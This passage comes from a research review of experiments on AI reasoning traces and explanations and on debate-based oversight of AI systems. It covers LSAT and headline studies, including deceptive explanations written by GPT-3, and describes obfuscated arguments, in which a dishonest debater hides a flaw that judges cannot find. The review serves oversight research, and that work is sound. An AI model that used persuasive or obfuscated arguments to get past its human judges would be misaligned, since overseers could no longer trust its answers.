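A larger study found that full traces did harm, but its groups differed in several ways at once. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with an AI chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and the third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

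| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The full-trace group scored significantly lower than the other two, but the cause could be the length of the trace, the model or the button. This group used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose traces are open to view, while the other groups used GPT-5, which shows only summaries. Fernandes and colleagues made the comparison fairer by choosing questions on which both models got five out of ten, but the models still write differently and may make different kinds of mistakes. Participants could also chat freely with the model, so the quality of its follow-up replies may have affected their scores.

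The researchers argue that the button should have helped because it let people form their own view before they saw the answer. That is plausible, though the answer often appears partway through a trace.

Comparing the summary with the answer alone is cleaner, because GPT-5 produced both. People who saw summaries, which commercial chatbots commonly show, trusted the AI significantly more, but their scores on these questions were practically the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 of a question worse with the summary to 0.2 better.

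All three groups badly overestimated their scores. They all guessed about eight, but the full-trace group overestimated most because it got fewer questions right. Participants had a reason to guess carefully, because the researchers promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate and nothing for a high score. The traces also didn't help people tell which of their answers to doubt. On a 100-point scale, confidence was only five to seven points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and the groups didn't differ significantly.

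The published scores don't separate out the questions the chatbot got wrong, so they don't show directly whether trace readers accepted more wrong answers. Some results suggest they did. Someone who copied every answer would have scored five, and the full-trace group came closest to that. In written comments, 35% of that group described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's reasoning. About one in ten found the full trace a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it.

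### Explanations written to persuade

The case against explanations is strongest when they are meant to persuade the reader. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness for an AI's predictions. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, but reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on its right ones, and people's decisions became no more accurate on average. Palod and colleagues describe the same pattern, and their one-sided explanation comes closer to it than their trace does.

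*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written to make people believe something false. In the study, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI. Some saw only a label, "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for each headline, and the researchers selected the best ones.

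A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The explanations made people's judgments worse, but they account for only about 30% of the combined effect. The rest came from the label's verdict, and almost every AI answer contains a verdict.

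Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may be responsible, as they are for the spread of false news. A simpler possibility is that misleading feedback had more room to move ratings, since someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point but down by three.

The most useful finding for anyone designing a format is that, for false headlines, people believed the AI less when its deceptive explanation was logically invalid (effect −0.35, p = 0.02). The researchers called an explanation invalid if its claims wouldn't prove the verdict even if they were true. For true headlines that the AI called false, invalidity made no significant difference.

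In the bathroom floor example, "The room is 12 feet long because it is 120 inches long and 120 inches is 12 feet" is valid but contains a false claim. "The room is 12 feet long because there are 12 inches in a foot" contains a true claim that doesn't support the conclusion. A reader can reject the second explanation from its wording alone, but has to know or work out the conversion to reject the first. To test a valid explanation about a headline on an unfamiliar event, a reader has to look something up, but participants in the experiment had only the AI's text.

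People who did better on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were no less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

### Traces that people find hard to follow

Raw traces are unlikely to persuade readers by being pleasant to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate the reasoning for five questions about which events happened at the same time. Each person saw one of four kinds of reasoning: raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of those traces, explanations a model wrote afterwards, or short, guaranteed-correct traces that a program built from the relevant facts.

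| | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Program-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step (out of 5) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (out of 5) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (out of 5) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces got the worst ratings on every question, but when Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on the different kinds of text, three learned most from the raw traces. The most useful text for training a model may therefore be the least suitable to show readers.

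Nobody in this study had to catch a wrong answer, so it can't show whether the easier texts are safer. Palod and colleagues' results suggest they may not be, because their participants preferred the one-sided explanation and accepted the most wrong answers when shown it.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

The opposite view is that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make checking easy enough. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats accepting an AI's answer as a choice about effort. A reader can solve the problem alone, check the AI's explanation, or just accept the answer, which takes no work. In its simplest form, and assuming that a check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when:

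p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is what the reader loses by accepting a wrong answer, and C is the effort of checking. An explanation can help by lowering C. But if checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, it doesn't lower C, and people will often accept the answer without doing either. According to the paper, this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. For example, checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes roughly as much reading as answering the question.

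Five experiments with 731 people used mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the way out. With easy mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions equally often with and without an explanation. With harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had an explanation. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to use, such as a route drawn on the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more for a correct answer.

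The same arithmetic helps explain the results with exam problems. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who guessed would earn 12.5 cents per problem on average, and those who checked perfectly would earn 25. The base pay was $3 for about 20 minutes, so the extra 12.5 cents was equal to the pay for about 50 seconds. That is far too little time to verify a long trace about an unfamiliar integral.

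*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) goes further, arguing that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however the AI explains itself. A maze is an exception because a reader can check a drawn route by looking at it. Few answers to medical, legal or historical questions can be checked that quickly, which is why a source that states the answer outright can reduce overreliance more than the AI's own explanation.

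The results of Fernandes and colleagues are compatible with the effort account, though they don't confirm it. Fernandes and colleagues think the results count against it, because they read it as predicting that long, effortful explanations reduce overreliance, and people overestimated their own scores most with the longest format. But the maze paper predicts that overreliance falls as explanations become easier to understand, so a long trace that is hard to check shouldn't help. People's estimates of their own scores also don't measure whether they accept wrong answers.

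### A study in which explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit on LSAT questions. Eighty people each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. One group of 20 saw only the AI's answer. The other groups also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability the AI gave to each option.

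| | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the AI's explanation did better whether the AI was right or wrong, and they were the only group to beat the AI's 60%. The standard in the second column is high, because people had to reject the AI's answer and also find the correct one. Still, people with the best format failed to do this for more than half of the AI's mistakes.

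The groups were small. Each faced 80 wrong AI answers, so the improvement in the second column is from 22 to 38 of them. The paper prints the same test result for recovery from errors as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. The 24-point gain in overall accuracy is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but the study needs repeating with more people.

Explanations didn't help with visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment with 100 people, those who saw the AI's explanation found the right panel only 16% of the time when the AI was wrong. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences weren't significant. In another experiment, 27 people were 37% accurate before any help, 50% after seeing the AI's choice, and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly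 changed when they saw the AI's choice, but rose significantly when they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help depends on the task. A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check whether an explanation follows. With a visual puzzle, the reader first has to match the explanation's words to the shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

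### What would reconcile the results?

The effort account explains many of these differences. Explanations helped with hard mazes and LSAT questions, where readers could check them against the material in front of them. They did harm with news headlines, where false claims looked like true ones, but less harm when the flaw was in the logic. The exam problems fall in between because participants had studied the subjects at school and could follow some of the steps.

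The two LSAT studies are harder to reconcile. Cohen and colleagues found a gain of 24 points from GPT-5's explanations, while Fernandes and colleagues found none from GPT-5's summaries, with about nine times as many people in each group. A summary of what a model considered may be harder to check against the question than an explanation written for a reader. Also, with only the AI's answers, people got 62% of the questions right in the larger study and 49% in the smaller one, so those in the larger study had less room to improve. If these differences don't explain the conflict, the larger study deserves more weight.

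The studies also disagree partly because some report average trust, total scores or the share of accepted answers that were wrong, instead of separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

A new experiment could test whether showing reasoning helps readers check answers or persuades them to accept them. Fernandes and colleagues propose keeping the task the same and varying whether readers have a quick way to verify an answer, such as a calculator or a search. All readers should see output from the same model, with no answer hidden behind a button. If reasoning works by making answers checkable, it should reduce acceptance of wrong answers when readers have the tool and do little when they don't. If it works by sounding convincing, acceptance of wrong answers should rise whenever the reasoning is shown. Another group could see text that is as long and fluent as the reasoning but contains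 no usable information about the answer. If that group accepted as many answers as the group shown real reasoning, the content of the reasoning would hardly matter.

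## Can a judge find the flaw in a large reasoning tree by opening only part of it?

A judge can find the flaw by opening a small part of a tree, but only with a clue to where it is. A subanswer might look wrong before anyone opens it, or an opponent who knows where the mistake is might point it out. Without a clue, the judge has to open most of the tree. In experiments, people have judged single steps of small trees and short extracts from long texts, with mixed results. There may be no published study in which people search a large tree with a limit on how much they can open.

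### Ten checks among 81 answers

Suppose a model splits a question into three subquestions, then splits each of those into three, and so on for four levels below the original question. The model directly answers the 3⁴ = 81 questions at the bottom level, called leaves. One of those answers is wrong, and the mistake carries up through every answer above it. The judge may examine only a limited number of steps, called the inspection budget.

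A judge who can check only ten of the 81 leaves, and picks them at random, has about a 12% chance of including the bad one. To have an even chance, they would need to check 41.

Starting at the top takes far fewer checks, only 12. The judge checks the three subanswers below the original question, opens the wrong one, checks the three answers below that, and continues down to a leaf. A fifth level would triple the number of leaves to 243 but add only three checks.

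The shortcut works only if the judge can tell at each level which of the three answers is wrong.

| Chance of picking the right branch at each level | Chance of reaching the bad leaf |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 62% | 15% |
| 33% (guessing) | 1% |

Twelve leaves picked at random would include the bad one 15% of the time. So a judge who picks the right branch less than about 62% of the time would reach the bad leaf more often by checking twelve at random.

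Choosing which branch to open is probably hardest near the top of the tree. In the bathroom problem, a reader can see from the numbers of tiles that the length looks wrong. In a large tree, the answers just below the top may be nearly as hard to judge as the original question, and a judge who opens the wrong branch there never reaches the mistake.

The mistake might also be in one of the 40 places in this tree where the model combines three answers into one. The model can combine correct answers wrongly or leave out a subquestion, and a judge who checks only leaves will miss both kinds of mistake.

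A judge needs to open very little of the tree if an opponent can find any error in it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can then verify a computation by reading very few bits, or yes-or-no values. One side writes out every step, the other points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed step and three to check it. The proof assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power, so it ignores the effort of finding the error.

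### When one failed step sinks the tree

A judge who checks several steps needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Under the weakest-link rule, they reject the whole tree if any step fails. This suits most calculations and proofs, where one wrong step can ruin the result, but the more steps the judge checks, the more likely they are to reject a correct tree because of a false alarm.

Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, and each verdict is independent. The chance of rejecting a tree with five sound steps is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 12 sound steps it is 46%, and with 81 it is 98%. To keep the false alarm rate for the 81-step tree at 5%, the judge could object to only about one sound step in 1,600.

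The rule also rejects some flawed trees for the wrong reason. Suppose the same judge catches 60% of flawed steps, and a five-step tree contains one flaw. The judge rejects the tree 67% of the time, but sometimes objects only to sound steps. Discrimination (d′) is 1.9 for a single step but only 1.2 for the whole tree.

If a step is rejected only when two independent judges both object to it, the chance of a false alarm across five sound steps drops from 23% to about 1%, but the chance of catching the flawed step also drops, from 60% to 36%.

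### Ought's film-review trees

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested the weakest-link rule on people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Each claim was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

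Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and rated how likely its claim was to be true given the subclaims or quotations beneath it. This divides up the work of judging an argument, rather than the work of answering a question as factored decomposition does.

The analysis covers 49 claims (24 true and 25 false) and 2,722 judgments. Ought tested each claim in three versions: alone (depth 0), with quotations directly beneath it (depth 1), and with subclaims between the claim and the quotations (depth 2). The depth-2 trees had about four steps each, and seven or eight people rated a typical step.

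Ought turned the ratings into a verdict by comparing one point in each step's range of ratings, such as the median, with a threshold. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed. The table shows the results for depth-2 trees with three settings. The numbers of rejected claims in the lower two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Rating used for each step, and threshold | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Precision (accepted claims that were true) | Recall (true claims accepted) | Accuracy |
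|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest rating, 23% | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| A quarter of the way up, 50% | 17 of 25 | 12 of 24 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median, 75% | 21 of 25 | 18 of 24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Only one false claim got through in the top row, but Ought chose that setting after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.8. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. With the setting in the middle row, judges rejected 68% of false claims and 50% of true ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25).

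The top row also shows how false alarms accumulate. Each tree had about 32 ratings, and one very low rating could in effect be enough to reject it. If the ratings were independent, 14 of the 24 true claims would be rejected even if fewer than 3% of ratings were that low. Ought found that judges disagreed widely about the same step, so a few stray low ratings were likely.

The quotations probably helped, since without any evidence participants guessed correctly for only 20 of 51 claims. But Ought found no clear difference between depth 1 and depth 2, even though some depth-2 judges could read more text, so the experiment provides little evidence that a deeper tree is better than a shallow one.

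### Evidence that wasn't there

Ought examined nine false claims that passed with the setting in the middle row (the published scores imply eight). In eight of the nine, judges overlooked missing evidence in a step that looked complete. Overly complex steps also contributed to eight.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. The subclaims sound convincing together, but there is no subclaim that the political statement was the reason for the excitement.

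The opposing expert could respond only with quotations, which can't show that something is missing. Ought suggested letting opponents make their own claims, such as "nothing here says why the reviewer was pleased". The same problem arises when a reasoning tree about a bathroom overlooks an alcove.

Short extracts also removed context that judges needed. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", which fit the claim, but the reviewer used them to mean immature adults. Elsewhere, the review mentions that one of the group is a college graduate. Clues like this were scattered through the review, and the opponent had only about 200 characters.

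True claims failed for related reasons. A review can show that a film is good by describing scene after scene without ever saying so, and no short quotation conveys the effect of the whole passage. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed to eight of the 12 wrongful rejections.

The sample of claims was narrow, because the same Ought staff wrote each claim and its tree and chose claims that suited a tree of that size. Some participants also rated several steps of one tree, so they knew more than the design intended. Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built a forecasting tool. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results, and Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive and asked whether there had been any follow-up.

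The experiment tested only part of what a judge who can't open the whole tree has to do. People rated every step of every tree, so they never had to choose where to look. Even so, they often couldn't tell from a step alone whether it was sound, and any search through a tree relies on being able to do that.

### Judges who see only part of the text

In a related set-up, Ought did make judges decide what to ask. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to work out what an album reviewer thinks of the music but can read at most 650 characters. Two experts who have read the review propose different answers. One is honest, and the other tries to trick the judge. The judge can ask up to six questions. The experts can't misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appears in it.

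Each question produces two more answers, one from each expert, and a different judge chooses between them in the same way. The process ends when judges choose without asking another question. One tree was still unfinished after more than two months, when 22 people had worked on 42 subquestions.

Ought then introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree to explore one path and each yields to the other on the rest of the tree. This is much like following the wrong branch down, except that the experts choose the branch. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and gave no accuracy figures.

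Other researchers have limited how much of a text the judge can read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a passage, usually a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. They could always open the passage. In some trials they also saw quotations that professional writers had picked to support each answer, and in others they saw the quotations and the writers' arguments.

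Workers were most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with only the passage. Adding the arguments didn't help. Selected quotations are useful when a reader can read only a little, because they lead straight to the relevant lines.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, added counter-arguments and gave 16 of the best judges from a pilot study five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 75% of the time with the passage and quotations, and 72% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. They could decline to answer, and stronger incentives to do so when unsure lowered both figures, but the arguments still had no significant effect.

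Debate looked better when the judge could take part. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar stories, but its judges saw only the parts that the debaters quoted. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers, and the judge could question them for any number of rounds, though each round slightly lowered the judge's score. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

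| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge was right | 84% | 74% |
| Rounds, on average | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Judges of debates therefore did well after seeing only about a thirtieth of the story. The researchers' analysis of the mistakes suggests that an opponent matters because they have a reason to quote the key evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get that evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

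Even with debaters to help them, judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they judged incorrectly. In 25% of those debates, they stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

The difference between debate and consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04). The participants were 19 people connected with one university, and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. No group saw the quotations alone, the best format in the earlier study by Parrish and colleagues, so we can't tell how much of the 84% came from the exchange and how much from the quotations.

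Later experiments have used AI debaters with human judges, but the judges assessed claims rather than long texts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the claims were about COVID-19. Among judges who already held mainstream scientific views, debate raised accuracy from 64% to 71%, while consultancy lowered it from 63% to 56%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known technologies. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a short debate and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51% to 49% with consultancy.

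The title overstates this result. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages match 38 right answers from 92 judges at the start and 53 at the end. That final score isn't clearly better than guessing or than the final score for consultancy (p ≈ 0.25 on a simple comparison). Presentation can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that techniques such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

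None of these studies gave judges a reasoning tree, but they suggest that a small extract can be enough for a judge if someone who knows the whole text has a reason to pick the right one.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The opponent may not know where the flaw is either. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics problems in which dishonest debaters could build long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, but neither side could find the faulty step. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

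Suppose a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two different large primes, but a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into three ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. They keep dividing each range into three, making the same claim about each part, until there are 81 ranges. Exactly one of the 81 claims is false.

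The honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. So the honest debater knows the argument is wrong but can't say which range to open. The judge can't tell either, and is back to guessing, with a 1 in 81 chance of following the right path down.

The judge also can't reject an argument just because an opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. Almost every step in a flawed argument is still right, so the judge has to check a large share of the steps to tell it from a correct one.

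Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime-number example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is no evidence that the number is prime. They worry more about the physics arguments, which had no such giveaway. At the early branch points in their example trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. Honest arguments could also be long. Two of them already had about 30 questions each when less than half expanded.

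This can happen without dishonesty. A model that makes one mistake in a long solution may be unable to locate it, and a second model that reaches a different answer may be able to detect only that the answers differ.

Debaters can't just write out everything for a person to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI can reach an answer by a short computation whose human-checkable version is far too long to produce, so these methods explore only a limited path down the tree. The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), mentions a related weakness, that many judgments depend on several lines of evidence while a debate explores only one.

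Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument in two cases, when it is small enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or when it is robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

A more recent method takes the burden of finding the flaw off the opponent. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose as a way to train AI systems, one AI is the prover and the other is the estimator:

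1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and how those probabilities depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until it reaches something that a person can judge.

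The prover gains points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error and loses points when it gets the direction wrong. Both the gain and the loss grow with the size of the error.

In the example of the false claim about the prime number, the estimator can determine that one of the three ranges contains a factor, but not which one. It therefore gives each "no factor here" claim a two-thirds chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. The prover can't identify the false claim either. If it picks a range at random and says that two-thirds is too low, and someone then checks the claim, the prover gains one-third of a point if the claim is true, which happens two times in three, and loses two-thirds of a point if it is false, so on average it gains nothing.

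The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without finding the flaw. But if the estimator gives a low probability to a true subclaim, an honest prover who knows the answers can challenge the estimate, follow that subclaim down the tree, and collect its reward when a person confirms it.

The method works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose an honest argument has 20 necessary steps. A dishonest estimator can give each step a 95% chance of being right but claim that exactly one is wrong, which would make the conclusion certainly false. The prover can show that any of these probabilities is too low, but only by five percentage points, so its reward is small. The weakest-link rule applies here too, and the protocol can reject a correct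 argument.

Arguments with spare evidence are safer. Suppose someone claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, an estimator has to count a quarter of the supporting studies as wrong, so on average it has to give each one at least a 25% chance of being wrong. If the studies are sound, the prover can expose an error that large.

The guarantee also requires that the honest prover can answer every subquestion in its tree and that the people at the bottom judge correctly. It protects against a dishonest prover only on average over many questions. The computing power that the proof allows the estimator has a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

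The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the current authors found and fixed. The paper proves its results mathematically and doesn't test them on people.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method and removes some of these limits. The opponent doesn't have to estimate anything. It can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the prover then loses at once. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much each subclaim matters to the conclusion. The guarantee now holds for each question separately.

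They measure sensitivity with a number, ρ, and show that one random path down a tree with d levels exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For the studies of the drug, ρ is 4. With 99 studies at each of four levels, the tree would have about 96 million leaves, but one path would have at least a 1 in 256 chance of exposing the false claim. About 770 paths would raise that minimum to 95%.

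When all the subclaims have to hold, ρ is the number of subclaims. For the tree with three subclaims per claim and four levels, 3⁴ = 81, so the method saves nothing. Li and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing leaves avoids this problem if a judge can learn whether a leaf is right only by checking it. To be right about such a tree at least 90% of the time, a judge would need to check at least 65 of the 81 leaves.

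This is consistent with the figure of 23 bits for a million steps, which assumes the opponent already knows where the error is. If the opponent has only partial knowledge, the result depends on how much it knows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still lists obfuscated arguments among its unresolved concerns.

Opening part of a tree is therefore weakest as a check on long calculations and proofs, where every step has to hold. It is more useful when several independent pieces of evidence support the answer. A designer can sometimes add independent support by asking for a second method of reaching the answer. In the bathroom floor example, adding up the areas of the tiles shows that 60 is wrong without opening any part of the tree.

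### A test with a fixed budget

None of these experiments let people explore a tree branch by branch with a fixed limit on how many branches they could open. The interfaces that unfold on request let users open as much as they liked. Ought's game with six questions comes closest, but a new judge took over at every branch and Ought reported no success rate.

A direct test could use trees with three branches and four levels, half of them with a correct answer at the top. Each flawed tree would contain one mistake, which the researchers would carry up through the answers above it. Some mistakes should make those answers look odd, and others should leave them plausible. Some trees should also lack a subquestion, since judges in Ought's experiment often overlooked such gaps.

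Judges in three groups would each get 12 openings, and each opening would reveal one answer and the names of the subquestions beneath it. The first group would choose what to open. For the second, a computer would open 12 leaves at random. The third would choose with help from a model that flags a branch as doubtful, and the model should sometimes be wrong. A fourth group would read the same reasoning as prose, for as long as the other groups take on average. Repeating the test with six and 24 openings would show how quickly accuracy improves as the number of openings increases.

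Besides detection, false alarms and localisation, researchers should record every part of the tree that judges open. They could then work out how often judges pick the right branch at each level, which determines whether the shortcut works. If judges pick correctly 74% of the time at each level, they will reach the flawed leaf about 30% of the time, twice as often as random checks do. Detecting that difference would take about 120 flawed trees in each group, and more if each person judges several.

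## Do models acting as judges find errors more easily in structured reasoning?

Models usually find more errors when they check reasoning one piece at a time than when they read it all and give a single verdict. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking a narrow question about each piece, while mapping how the pieces connect seems to help less. For the strongest model in these comparisons, checking one piece at a time reduced false alarms but didn't help it find the faulty step.

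A model can read every step of a trace that most people would only skim, so limits on how much a judge can open matter much less when the judge is a model. The best layout for a model may therefore repeat each step beside everything it depends on, even though no person would want to read it. A person could then look at only the steps the model flagged as suspicious.

### Linking each step to its premises

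The premises of a step are the earlier steps that it needs. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define them as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a judge can verify the step. With the premises in brackets, the faulty solution to the bathroom problem looks like this:

> 1. The width is 60 inches. (the question)
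> 2. The width is 5 feet. (step 1)
> 3. The length is 120 inches. (the question)
> 4. The length is 12 feet. (step 3)
> 5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet. (steps 2 and 4)

A judge that checks whether step 4 follows doesn't need steps 1 and 2, which could only distract it. The links also separate the mistake in step 4 from its consequence in step 5, where the multiplication is right but one of the numbers is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call the consequence an accumulation error. Their method has four stages:

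1. For each step, a model reads everything before it and lists the premises.
2. The model checks the step for mathematical errors without seeing the rest of the solution.
3. The model checks whether the step follows from its premises.
4. A program follows the links and marks any sound step that rests on a faulty one as an accumulation error.

The researchers tested this on solutions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote for four sets of maths problems. From each set they took 50 solutions with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones, and GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions to create more faulty examples. Another model, o1-preview, produced the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the error labels in five.

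The paper reports an accuracy gain of 6 to 16 percentage points, but its full results range from a 5-point loss to a 17-point gain, depending on the judge and the problem set. The table shows the percentage of steps that two judges labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| | Sound steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 97 | 61 | 12 |
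| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89 | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 96 | 48 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94 | 55 | 45 |

The largest gains are in the last column, where the program labels the steps once the judge has caught the original mistake. That labelling helps show how far a mistake spreads, but the middle column is the relevant one for finding the first wrong step. The gain there was 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, and Llama also flagged more of the sound steps as wrong.

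The judges did better on planted errors than on natural ones. When GPT-4o could see all the earlier steps, it labelled 75% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors and 54% in those with natural errors. The experiments by Lim and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues used planted errors. If people also find these easier to detect, the detection rates in those experiments overstate how often people would catch errors in everyday use.

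### Checking one paragraph at a time

A list of premises can itself be wrong, and if it leaves one out, a sound step looks unsupported. Fang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Graph of Verification* (2026) that models can't reliably extract premises from ordinary prose. Their method checks reasoning in pieces, which can be as small as a single sum or as large as a paragraph. It checks each piece after the ones it depends on and stops at the first failure.

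The method works extremely well on an artificial task. A program starts with a row of numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row, and continues until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions, and about half the test cases contain one wrong digit. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 out of 100 when it checked the whole triangle at once, and 98.1 when it checked each sum with only the two numbers it needed. (The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the sound solutions accepted and the flawed solutions in which the judge names the first wrong step. It is high only if both are.)

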